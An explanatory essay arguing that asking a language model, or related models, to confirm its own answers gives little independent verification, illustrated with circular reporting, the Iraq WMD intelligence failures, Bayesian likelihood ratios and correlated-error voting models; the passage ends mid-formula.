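# Why asking a model to confirm its own claims fails as verification

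## What makes one report confirm another

People often check an AI language model's answer by asking the same model, or a similar one, again. In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its reports are true. Wittgenstein was writing about memory, but the image also fits this habit.

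The newspaper example comes at the end of a short argument. Someone is unsure when a train leaves and checks by recalling how the timetable page looked. Wittgenstein denies that this resembles looking at the timetable. The remembered page would have to be correct, and if nobody can test it, it cannot confirm the first memory. Justification, in G. E. M. Anscombe's translation, "consists in appealing to something independent". The German original, *Philosophische Untersuchungen*, has *eine unabhängige Stelle*, which a later translation renders as "an independent authority". *Stelle* can mean a place or an office. Wittgenstein was arguing more broadly against the idea of a language that only its speaker could understand, but the newspaper example does not depend on that argument.

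The man with the newspapers can use a second copy to check the printing, though. If the ink has smudged the hour of a concert, another copy will show whether the figure was a 3 or an 8. It can't show whether the reporter had the hour right, because both copies came off the same press.

Verification here means a procedure whose result depends on whether the claim is true. Someone who rings the concert hall to check that a concert starts at eight will probably hear a different time if it doesn't, whereas someone who buys another copy of the newspaper will read "eight" either way. The dependence is a matter of degree, since the clerk at the hall can make mistakes too. Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1999) calls this idea diagnosticity in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*: evidence is diagnostic when it changes how likely the competing hypotheses are relative to one another. In Heuer's example, a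 high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause one. A checker (whatever judges the claim, such as a model, a person, a program or a lookup in a document) has no diagnostic value if it accepts true and false claims equally often, however confident its wording.

### Circular reporting and corroboration

In circular reporting, one source reaches the reader by several routes and so looks like several sources. Noah Tavlin, in *How false news can spread*, describes two common forms. In one, several publications pick up the same false item, and a later writer treats the number of publications as verification. In the other, publication A prints something false, publication B reprints it, and A then cites B as its source.

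Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, is an example of the loop. In 2009 someone added the wrong release year, 1991, to the article, and a BBC article repeated it in 2011. Because the BBC usually counts as a reliable source, the error then became hard to remove, even though inquiries to primary sources kept turning up 1989. The correct year was restored only after a television station, KSNV, covered the error in 2019. Nobody after the first editor had to be dishonest, or even especially careless, for the error to persist. Some of the intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war had the same fault, with much graver results.

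The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a training manual for American analysts, lists circular reporting among the pitfalls of judging information. It also separates the reliability of a source from the quality of a particular piece of information, which people tend to merge. An excellent source can pass on third- or fourth-hand information, and may openly say so. So the manual has analysts ask whether a human source's report is first-, second- or third-hand, and whether a different collection discipline supports it, such as intercepted signals that match what an informant has reported.

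Those analysts want corroboration, which is support for a claim from a source whose errors do not depend on those of the first source. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces the rating scales from the US Army's field manual FM 2-22.3, which grade the source and the information separately. A source is rated A if it has a history of complete reliability. Information is rated 1, the top grade, only when independent sources confirm it, so an A source can't raise its own report to a 1 by repeating it, and neither can a language model with an excellent record.

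Corroboration requires two reports to have independent errors, which is a stricter condition than the reporters having no contact. Two reporters who have never met or read each other's work can still make the same mistake if both called the same press officer.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for computing with them. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of how each passage continues. The mathematics magazine Plus points out that this teaches a model to sound plausible rather than to be correct, which is why developers add further stages of training. In the magazine's simplified example, if a mistake about the capital of Australia appears often enough in the text, a model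 might repeat it, or answer Canberra with less certainty than it should. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and a user's questions do not change them.

When a user asks something, the model's input is the conversation so far. This includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and any documents or search results that someone has added. From this text and the weights the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation with the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. Many current models write out a long stretch of reasoning before the answer proper, but those tokens come from the same procedure. In symbols, an answer is a sample from

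P(answer | weights, conversation).

Facts about the world enter that expression only through what the weights retain from training and what someone has put into the conversation. No term in it refers to the treaty, the concert or the train.

Asking the same question in a new conversation therefore gives another draw from the same distribution. The writer for Plus saw this after asking ChatGPT several times which methods had made it more accurate after pre-training. The answers varied, but two methods appeared every time. The repetition shows only that the model produces those two readily, though it may still be reasonable to trust them more than the rest.

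Whether asking a model again helps depends on where its error came from. A Scientific American article on a method for detecting what researchers call confabulations separates errors caused by the randomness of generation from those caused by incorrect training data or failures in reasoning. Asking again can expose a random error because other answers may not contain it. If the training text was wrong, every answer may repeat the same mistake.

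### One wrong date, checked four ways

Suppose a user asks a model what year Britain and the United States signed the Jay Treaty. The correct answer is 1794, but the model answers 1795, the year the US Senate approved the treaty. Suppose also that the model gives 1795 in seven answers out of ten because its training text often links that year to the treaty.

The quickest check is self-verification, which means asking a model whether an answer it gave is correct, for example by typing "Is 1795 correct?" The model is fairly likely to say yes, because it still has the weights that favoured 1795 and the conversation now contains that date twice, once in its reply and once in the user's question. It might also retract the answer, but a retraction is hard to interpret, because the same question about a correct answer of 1794 might have produced one too. In that case the reply would depend mostly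 on the doubt the user seemed to express and hardly at all on the treaty's actual date.

A more patient user opens twenty new conversations and asks the original question in each. This method, called self-consistency, samples one model many times and treats the share of matching answers as confidence. About fourteen of the twenty answers will be 1795, which gives the user the wrong year with about 70 percent confidence. Because matching answers can be worded differently, the method in Scientific American uses a second language model to group them by meaning, so that "in 1795" and "the two countries signed it in 1795" would count as the same answer. Two hundred samples would give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers 1795, but they wouldn't show whether that year is correct. If the model instead gave 1794 seven times out of ten, the first answer would have been an unlucky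 draw and the majority would have corrected it. The user can't tell from the counts alone which of these situations they are in.

The user might instead check the date with a larger model from the same developer. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as the different sizes of one release, and same-family checking means checking a model's answer with another model in its family. The larger model has its own weights, so if the smaller model confused two dates that the training text kept apart, the larger one may well answer 1794. But if the text itself confused the dates, and the developer trained both models on much the same text, the larger model has probably learned the same confusion. Developers also sometimes train small models on the output of large ones, which can pass the large model's errors to the small one.

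Cross-family checking uses a model from a different family, usually built by a different developer. The weights and many of the training choices are different. The training text may differ much less, since developers draw on the same public web, books and reference works. How much this overlap matters varies by subject, but it mattered a great deal for the bias that *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) documents in language models' answers about the world's writing systems. The study collected 12,000 answers from four families, using Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and compared the patterns in how the answers deviated. The rank correlation was between 0.85 and 0.98 for all six pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

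The original design used a single model as both research instrument and object of study, and the study treats agreement among four model families as the cure for that circularity. The agreement does support the claim about models, because it shows that the bias is not a quirk of one company's training. But it gives almost no support to the models' own claims about writing systems, since counting the models as four sources would count one shared bias four times. The study covers only small or older models and a single subject, so its correlations can't be applied to treaty dates.

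### What two checks can share

The four practices differ in which of four things they keep the same between the first answer and the check. The evidence is the material a judgment rests on, whether text from training or a document supplied with the question. The trained model is the set of weights. The conversation is the rest of the model's input, such as the wording of the question and any earlier answers. The method of checking is the task itself, such as recalling a date, judging a proposed date, or comparing a date with a document.

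| Practice | Evidence | Trained model | Conversation | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verification | Same | Same | Same, with the first answer in view | Judging a date instead of recalling one |
| Self-consistency | Same | Same | Same question, earlier answers out of view | Same, followed by a count |
| Same-family checking | Largely the same | Different weights, common lineage | Depends on what the user passes on | Recalling or judging, as the user chooses |
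| Cross-family checking | Overlapping, usually to an unknown degree | Different | Depends on what the user passes on | Recalling or judging, as the user chooses |

None of the four, in its plain form, brings in evidence chosen for its independence from the first answer. Cross-family checking comes closest, but the user rarely knows how much training text the two developers had in common. Giving the models a search engine doesn't guarantee independence either. If two models from different families search the web and both land on the same page that gives 1795, the user still has only one source, and treating the two answers as confirmation is circular reporting. By contrast, if the user gives the original model the text of the treaty, which ends with the date of signature, and asks it to find the date there, the result depends on the treaty even though the model's weights haven't changed.

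The conversation is the easiest thing to change and the easiest to overlook. Alex Haley, researching the family history behind the novel *Roots* (1976), told a seminar of Gambian experts about an ancestor named Kunta Kinte. He later met a man in the town of Juffure whose strikingly similar story turned out to be a retelling of what Haley had told the experts. Asking a model "Is 1795 correct?" has the same flaw, because the question contains the answer the model is supposed to confirm. So does pasting the first model's answer, with all its reasoning, into a second model and asking for an opinion. Asking the first model "When did the two countries sign the treaty?" in a new conversation avoids this flaw, but the model's weights and training text are still the same.

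A change of method can sometimes expose an error even when everything else stays the same. When asked only for the year the treaty was signed, the model gives 1795. When asked to lay out the treaty's history in order, it may also include the fact that the text crossed the Atlantic months before the Senate's vote in June 1795, which makes a London signing in 1795 look doubtful. Because both answers come from the same weights and training text, this works only if the surrounding facts are right. If the training text had put the whole sequence a year later, the model's chronology would have been consistent but wrong.

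## What intelligence inquiries found about repeated and fabricated sources

Intelligence analysts have also mistaken a consistent story for a confirmed one. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for the government, the American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they believed it was making them in mobile laboratories. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons and found no evidence of the laboratories. President George W. Bush appointed a commission to explain the error. The opening chapter of its report, the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), traced nearly all the reporting on the laboratories to one man, codenamed Curveball.

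### One man and almost 100 reports

Curveball arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum, as Prados (2007) recounts in *The Record on Curveball*. He presented himself as a chemical engineer who had worked on the mobile laboratories. The German foreign intelligence service interviewed him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which distributed them to the CIA and the other agencies. Curveball spoke English and Arabic, the Germans translated his words into German, and the DIA translated the German into English. Only one American official met him before the war.

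Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA sent out almost 100 reports from Curveball. In December 2000 the agencies still noted that the claim came from "a single source" and that they could not confirm it. Most of the new information after that also came from Curveball, yet by September 2002 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units.

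The Commission saw how repetition can have this effect when it reviewed articles on Iraq's weapons from the President's Daily Brief, the set of short articles the president receives each morning. It wrote that a "daily drumbeat" of reports on one topic "gives an impression of confirming evidence" even when they all come from a single source. The Commission was describing the Brief's format in general, but its description fits the Curveball reports well.

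The agencies did have other sources. In the Estimate, they attributed their information about the laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources", and on 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that other sources had corroborated an eyewitness. His claim of corroboration was based on three people, who had each supplied one report.

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | Claim | Outcome |
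|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | Iraq had several mobile units, and one had begun making biological agents as early as 1997 | The CIA questioned him in March 2004, concluded that he had invented his account, and recalled it that May |
| Another asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | Iraq had transportable production facilities | Recanted in October 2003, but the DIA neither recalled nor corrected the report |
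| A defector whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had introduced | One, in early 2002 | Iraq decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories to evade inspectors | The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but did not recall the report |
| An unnamed source | One | Iraq had fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | The Commission called this source problematic too, but kept the details in its classified report |

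None of the three was Curveball under another name. The CIA later looked for signs that the Iraqi National Congress had coached Curveball and found none. So the agencies made two mistakes. They mistook many reports from one man for a body of evidence, and they mistook agreement among separate, unvetted people for corroboration. It is unclear from the published record why those people told compatible stories, though asylum seekers and exiles may have had similar reasons to do so. The Commission put more weight on the analysts' existing expectation that Iraq was hiding weapons, which led them to readily accept reports that fitted it.

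### Checks that would have come out the same either way

A CIA memorandum of December 2002 listed the analysts' grounds for believing Curveball. His reports were detailed, other intelligence showed that the facilities he described existed, and American contractors had replicated his design and found that it worked. United Nations inspectors had also found Iraqi military documents that discussed mobile fermentation. At a meeting the day before the memorandum, a CIA officer had objected that the buildings proved only that Curveball had been there, and that he could have found some of the rest in public sources.

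She had a point, because the buildings would have stood in the same places and the design would have worked for the contractors whether or not Iraq had ever built a mobile laboratory. These checks made the story more plausible but had little diagnostic value, in Heuer's terms. The memorandum also mentioned that several foreign services had judged Curveball's core reporting reliable, but they were judging the same man's account.

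Some evidence did bear directly on the claim. In 2001 two foreign services noticed that satellite images showed a wall across the route that the mobile trailers supposedly took in and out of one site. Analysts set this aside and suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary structure to deceive satellite surveillance. When images failed to show a transportable facility that the other asylum seeker had described, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it. A CIA memorandum likewise presented years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors as a sign that the units were "well hidden", and it is hard to think of an observation that analysts would by then have accepted as evidence against the laboratories.

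After the invasion, troops found two suspicious trailers. Officials showed Curveball photographs of them, in effect asking him to verify his own claims, and he picked out parts that he said resembled those in the laboratories he had described. In May 2003 the CIA cited the trailers as evidence of a biological weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group examined the trailers themselves and concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

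Records and other witnesses eventually discredited Curveball's story. He had said that his office started the mobile programme in 1995, but his former supervisors told CIA analysts that he lost his job there that year. He had also described a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers at a production site, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. When CIA officers questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

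British officials had relied on similar reports. According to the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, a foreign service had been passing on accounts of mobile laboratories from a new source since early 2000. The source was almost certainly Curveball. In September 2002 an established British source relayed another person's account of mobile fermentation systems designed for the military, allegedly to make protein for food and animal feed. That person was suspicious of the systems but did not connect them with biological warfare. The committee called the account "a degree of corroboration". The dossier that the government published that month described it as intelligence that "confirms" the mobile facilities, and Prime Minister Tony Blair used the same verb in the House of Commons.

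### How a known fabricator's report stayed in use

The CIA and a foreign service judged the defector from the Iraqi National Congress a fabricator soon after the DIA first interviewed him in February 2002, and the DIA sent out a notice in May. Yet two months later analysts were using his report again. They used it in the October Estimate, and Powell used it at the United Nations.

The Commission found that this happened because the DIA had sent the notice as a separate document and left the original report in circulation, with no electronic link between the two. An analyst who opened the report had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the defector it concerned, which the text did not always make obvious. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended the meetings on 2 and 3 February 2003 at which officials checked Powell's speech. He did not object because he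 did not realise that the passage under discussion came from that defector.

Tracing an error forward was just as difficult, because the agencies had no system that recorded which sources had gone into which finished papers and briefings. After recalling a report, they could not list everything that needed correcting. By 2005 the DIA had begun to reissue a fabricator's reports with the warning attached, and the CIA's director was working on procedures to link reports, notices and corrections across all the agencies.

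Even a list of citations might not have shown all the damage from Curveball's reporting. Some chemical weapons analysts had doubted that Iraq held large stocks, but the belief that it had a hidden, mobile biological programme, which came mostly from Curveball, helped to persuade them otherwise. One CIA analyst told the Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological weapons] confidence".

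### The Niger uranium reports

The claim that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger also reached Washington by several routes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the CIA issued a first report on 15 October 2001 and a more detailed one on 5 February 2002. Both relied on the same foreign intelligence service, which the press has widely identified as Italian. The Commission counted three reports from that service in late 2001 and early 2002. One included the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement, signed in July 2000, for 500 tons of uranium.

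Much of the background was true. Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican had visited Niger in February 1999, and reports from that year had mentioned plans for the trip. Iraq had bought uranium ore from Niger before, and uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. Anyone who checked these details would have found them correct, much as the analysts found Curveball's buildings where he had said they were.

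Several inquiries were more useful. In 2001 the CIA asked French intelligence about a rumour that 200 tons of yellowcake, a lightly processed uranium ore, had gone missing. Alain Chouet, who ran the relevant French division, confirmed that the supplies were secure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'* reports that after the October report, the US embassy in Niger consulted the head of the French-led consortium that ran the country's mines.

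In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger, where he had contacts. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state and would have known of one. He also said that an Iraqi delegation had met him in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, and that he had let the subject drop. His account weakened the claim of a sale but gave some support to the idea that Iraq was interested in one. The forged documents may have prompted the mission. In the Los Angeles Times' *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence*, Wilson recalled that the CIA's briefing mentioned a sales agreement that sounded like the one in those documents.

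Those documents reached American officials on 9 October 2002, when an Italian journalist gave them to the US embassy in Rome. The agencies now seemed to have two kinds of evidence, a foreign service's reports of an agreement and papers relating to the agreement itself. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the papers that month. The CIA's analysts did not obtain copies for several months, and meanwhile kept answering officials' questions with their established view, without mentioning the doubts.

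The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recognised the forgery almost as soon as it received copies. The letterhead was faulty, the signatures were false, and the agreement cited a law that was out of date. One paper referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The IAEA reported its finding to the Security Council on 7 March 2003. When the CIA finally examined the papers, it agreed. It also concluded that the foreign service's original reports had drawn on them, which meant that the reports and the papers were one source. The CIA recalled the three reports in early April, almost eighteen months after issuing the first.

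The CIA may have had an earlier chance to notice. The blog emptywheel quotes a news story in which a retired American intelligence official said that the CIA's station chief in Rome once threw out a man offering such papers after seeing that they were fake. The official said the agency later circulated the Italian report because it did not know that the Italians were relying on the same man. The official is anonymous and the date of the meeting is uncertain, so this is only a lead.

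### The British evidence

In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President Bush attributed the uranium claim to the British government, which had published it in September 2002. The Butler Review committee concluded that both governments' statements were well founded. Britain had claimed only that Iraq "sought" uranium, and the committee found that "several different sources" had indicated that this was the purpose of the 1999 visit to Niger. Separate intelligence concerned inquiries in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The committee reasoned that the forged documents did not undermine Britain's assessment because Britain did not have them when it made that assessment.

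That last argument shows only that British analysts had not read the forgeries. The CIA had not received them either when it issued its three reports, yet those reports turned out to depend on the forgeries. The British evidence is independent only if the people who supplied it did not draw on the forgeries, and an outsider can't check this. According to The Independent, Britain refused to disclose the material even to the IAEA, because a foreign service had provided it. Vincent Cannistraro, a former senior CIA official, told the newspaper that some text from the 2001 report had reappeared in the forged documents and that the British intelligence seemed to come from the same discredited source.

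But Cannistraro was drawing an inference, whereas Butler's committee had access to the intelligence. The Congo reports also concerned a different country. The IAEA interviewed the Iraqi ambassador, read extracts from his travel report and found nothing about uranium, but it acknowledged that it could not show that Iraq had never sought any. The US Senate's intelligence committee took a middle position in its *Niger Conclusions*. It found that, until the forged documents arrived in October 2002, analysts could reasonably think that Iraq may have been seeking uranium from Africa. No credible evidence of a sale remains. The public record does not settle whether Britain had several sources for an attempt to buy uranium or one source repeated several times.

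### Working rules for sources

The US Army grades the reliability of a source separately from the quality of its information. One mistake with Curveball was that the DIA's human intelligence service merged the two. It regarded itself as a "conduit" for his reports and held that analysts validated the source if they found his information credible. The analysts had never met him and could judge only whether his account was plausible and consistent. The agencies then described him as "credible" in the Estimate. The Commission thought that they probably meant technically plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable. Separate grades would have shown that the information was plausible but that no American agency had vetted the man who supplied it.

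Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, now set the rules for describing evidence. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, tells analysts to cite the "most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. It also strongly encourages them to summarize the sources as a whole, stating which ones matter most to the main judgments and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". An honest summary for the mobile laboratories would have stated that almost all the information came from one man, and that one of the three people who agreed with him was a known fabricator.

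Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), lists what an analyst might need to disclose about a source, including its access to the information, its motives and whether anyone has validated it. It also separates likelihood from confidence, which readers easily confuse. Likelihood concerns an event, such as whether Iraq has a weapon, while confidence concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. By that standard, the 70 percent agreement in the Jay Treaty example is not a measure of confidence, because it does not reflect the quality of the evidence.

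ODNI issued the current versions of both directives in 2015, replacing versions from 2007, and its *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists them. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the agencies' joint website, the director approved Directive 203 again in June 2023. The stated amendments concern annual training and the official who hears analysts' complaints. Directive 206 now has a supplementary standard for public, commercial and open-source information.

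These rules would have helped more with Curveball than with the Niger reports. An analyst can cite only the earliest source they can trace, and a foreign intelligence service may not say where it got a report. Before anyone matched the Niger reports with the forged papers, a careful analyst could have traced them only to the Italian service.

Heuer had already warned about redundant evidence in his 1999 book, which he based on articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. Information may be consistent only because it is highly correlated or redundant, he wrote, in which case many reports may be "no more informative than a single report". He advised analysts to ask how well the available evidence represents everything that could be known. If they can't tell, they should have little confidence in the conclusion, however well the reports agree.

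Heuer also gave a reason to doubt that recalling a report is enough. He described an experiment in which researchers caused people to do well or badly at logic problems by teaching them well or poorly. The researchers then explained what they had done, but the participants kept their mistaken impressions of their ability. Heuer tentatively suggested that people build an explanation around evidence and keep the explanation even after the evidence is discredited. An analyst who read a report a year before its recall may therefore still be influenced by it.

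### How far the comparison with language models goes

A language model differs from Curveball in some ways. He could have seen a mobile laboratory if one had existed, and he had a motive to lie, since the CIA suspected that he wanted permanent asylum. Much of vetting a human source is asking about access and motive. A model answering from memory has no fresh access to the event, and it can be wrong without any intent to deceive. There are no travel records to compare with its answer. Pressing it about an inconsistency may produce a new answer, but that is weaker evidence than a witness's failure to explain a wall he should have walked past.

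This difference makes repetition less useful with a model than with an honest witness, who can remember something new in a second interview. 100 reports from a real engineer might have contained far more than one report did, but a model answering from memory has no new information to add. Repetition is more useful with a model than with a careful liar, because it can expose the model's random errors, whereas the liar will stick to the story.

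A check is still useful only if its result would have been different had the claim been false. The contractors' working design and the ambassador's real visit to Niger fail this test. The travel records pass it, and so does a calendar, which anybody could have used to find that 7 July 2000 was a Friday. Having a second model rate an answer as plausible, detailed and consistent repeats what the CIA's analysts did with Curveball. Having several models approve the same answer is like relying on the foreign services that all endorsed one man's reports.

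Model users face the same problem with recalls. If a user copies a model's wrong answer into notes and later gives those notes to another model, the error may come back as if from a separate document. Deleting the original conversation doesn't help. The user needs a record of where the answer came from and where it went, which the agencies also lacked.

The inquiries can't show how often such errors happen. Governments set them up because something had gone badly wrong, and the Commission called hindsight "an occupational hazard" of its work. Nobody counted the single-source reports that turned out to be true, or the times a second service rightly agreed with the first. The inquiries also can't isolate the effect of repetition, because the Commission blamed the intelligence failure about biological weapons mainly on what analysts already assumed about Iraq.

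The evidence about who knew what is weaker still. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said he had warned Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, about Curveball before Powell's speech. Prados records that both men denied it. The documents are better evidence of how a claim travelled, and they establish that even people whose job is to tell sources apart can mistake one source for several. To measure how often that happens, someone would have to choose a set of claims before knowing which were false, then count the false ones that passed the checks.

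## How much a second yes is worth when errors are shared

If someone has made that count and knows what share of a model's false claims a checker lets through, they can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to calculate how much the checker's approval is worth.

### What a yes does to the odds

Before the check, a claim has some probability of being true, P(true). After the checker says yes, that probability becomes

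P(true | yes) = P(yes | true) × P(true) / P(yes)

where P(yes | true) is the share of true claims that the checker accepts. Replacing "true" with "false" throughout gives the probability that the claim is false despite the yes. Dividing one expression by the other cancels P(yes) and leaves

P(true | yes) / P(false | yes) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(yes | true) / P(yes | false)]

The left side is the odds that an approved claim is true. They equal the odds before the check multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the checker is to say yes to a true claim than to a false one. The denominator of that ratio is the checker's false acceptance rate, the share of false claims it accepts.

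Suppose a model's claims are true 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and a checker accepts 95% of the true ones. Out of 100 claims, 80 are true and the checker accepts 76 of them. The value of its yes depends on how many of the 20 false claims it also accepts.

| False acceptance rate | False claims accepted, out of 20 | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Chance the claim is true after a yes | Chance the claim is true after a no |
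|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4.75 | 95% | 20% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.19 | 83% | 50% |
| 95% | 19 | 1 | 80% | 80% |

If the checker accepts 95% of both true and false claims, the user learns nothing from either answer. The same is true whenever it accepts both at the same rate (a likelihood ratio of one), whether that rate is high or low. If it accepts false claims more often than true ones, a yes counts against the claim. For example, if it accepted all 20 false claims and 95% of the true ones, a yes would lower the user's confidence from 80% to about 79%.

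These checkers would seem equally good if tested only on claims known to be true. Ranking them by how often they agree with the model would order them from worst to best, because they confirm 80, 92 and 95 of the 100 claims.

The false acceptance rate also has to be measured on this particular model's false claims. A checker might reject four-fifths of the false statements an examiner invents for a test, and still accept four-fifths of the model's false claims because it makes the same mistakes as the model. Correlated errors do harm by raising the false acceptance rate. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same items more often than the separate error rates would produce by chance.

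A checker can't make up for a high false acceptance rate by accepting more true claims. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, derives the limit. No checker can accept more than 100% of true claims, so one that accepts 80% of false claims has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. In the example, a yes from that checker would raise confidence from 80% to at most a little over 83%. If the checker accepts 99% of false claims, a yes would raise confidence from 80% to at most 80.2%.

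### Two checkers and the same false claim

The user could also ask another checker. If both have the top row's rates, it is tempting to multiply by 4.75 twice, which takes the odds from 4 to 1 up to 19 to 1 and then to about 90 to 1, or 99%. But the claims that reach the second checker with a yes attached are no longer a fair sample of the model's claims. The false ones among them have all fooled the first checker, so the second yes has its own likelihood ratio:

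P(second yes | true, first yes) / P(second yes | false, first yes)

The bottom half depends on false agreement, which is two checkers accepting the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens from three numbers. Let p1 and p2 be the two checkers' false acceptance rates, and let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated. The share of false claims that both accept is

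FA = p1 p2 + r √( p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2) )

We can derive this by scoring each checker 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both accept, so its average is FA. Subtracting p1 p2 gives the covariance of the scores. Their correlation is this covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives the formula, whose first term is the overlap expected by chance and whose second is what the correlation adds.

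The error rates also set limits on the overlap, known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p1, p2)

The false claims that two checkers both accept can't outnumber those the better checker accepts alone. If one accepts 70% of false claims and the other 60%, they must overlap on at least 30%, because the rates add up to 130%. This lower limit matters for language models, some of which accept claims very readily. When Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models whether claims were true, the two rates added up to more than 100% in just over half of the cases.

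A more careful pair of checkers might have false acceptance rates of 10% and 5%. If both check 1,000 false claims, the first accepts 100 and the second accepts 50.

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | As a share of all false claims | Share of the better checker's errors that the other catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.4 | About 31 | About 3.1% | About 38% |
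| About 0.69, the highest possible | 50 | 5% | None |

The correlation can't reach 1 here because a checker that makes 100 errors can't make exactly the same errors as one that makes 50. Each checker is as accurate in the bottom row as in the top one, yet false agreement is ten times as common. To find out which row applies, someone has to check whether the two were wrong about the same claims, because testing them separately would not reveal this.

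The same formula applies to the user who hoped for 99% confidence, whose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both checkers accept 10.4% of false claims, so the second approves 52% of those that got past the first. If their verdicts on true claims are unrelated, the likelihood ratio of the second yes falls from 4.75 to about 1.8, and confidence rises from 95% to about 97%. If the second checker always repeats the first, the ratio is one and confidence stays at 95%.

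A less correlated second checker can still be the worse choice if it makes more errors. Suppose two checkers each accept 5% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Both will accept about 2.2% of false claims. Replacing the second checker with one that accepts 20% of false claims, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the first's, raises that rate to 2.7%. The replacement makes more mistakes, and some of them coincide with the first checker's by chance.

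### What correlation does to a vote

Much of the confidence people place in panels goes back to a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

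If each voter is independently right 80% of the time, the share of correct votes in a large group will almost certainly be close to 80%, so the majority will be right. Small groups also do better than a single voter. A majority vote among three such voters is right about 90% of the time, and among nine it is right 98% of the time.

If the nine voters always make the same mistakes, they are right 80% of the time, the same as one voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot does not prevent shared mistakes, because it does not remove causes that affect all the voters. Jurors in a trial have heard the same witnesses and perhaps sat in the same hot room. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, it is more likely that a witness was misleading, and so more likely that the other jurors are wrong too.

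Condorcet's jury model assumes that votes depend directly on whether the defendant is guilty. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that courtroom votes depend instead on a body of evidence, which in turn depends on whether the defendant is guilty. If that evidence is misleading, adding competent jurors makes the wrong verdict more certain, because they all read the same evidence. For language models, much of the shared evidence is the training text.

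Suppose voters are right 95% of the time on three-quarters of the questions but only 35% of the time on the rest, which are misleading, and that their answers to any given question are independent. Each voter is right 80% of the time overall. A panel of three deciding by majority vote is right 81.5% of the time, a gain of 1.5 points. A panel of nine is right 79.3% of the time, slightly less than a single voter. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 75%, because it gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading one wrong.

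The example meets Condorcet's requirement that voters be right more often than not, but only on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general conflict between this requirement and independence. Votes become independent only when everything that influences all the voters is held fixed, including any misleading evidence, and in some of those cases the voters are more likely to be wrong than right. It concludes that the theorem's claim that very large groups are almost certain to be right is untenable, but that the more modest claim that larger groups do better can survive under weaker assumptions.

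A simple way to express the loss is the effective number of votes, which is how many independent checkers would carry as much information as a given correlated panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. For k checkers whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

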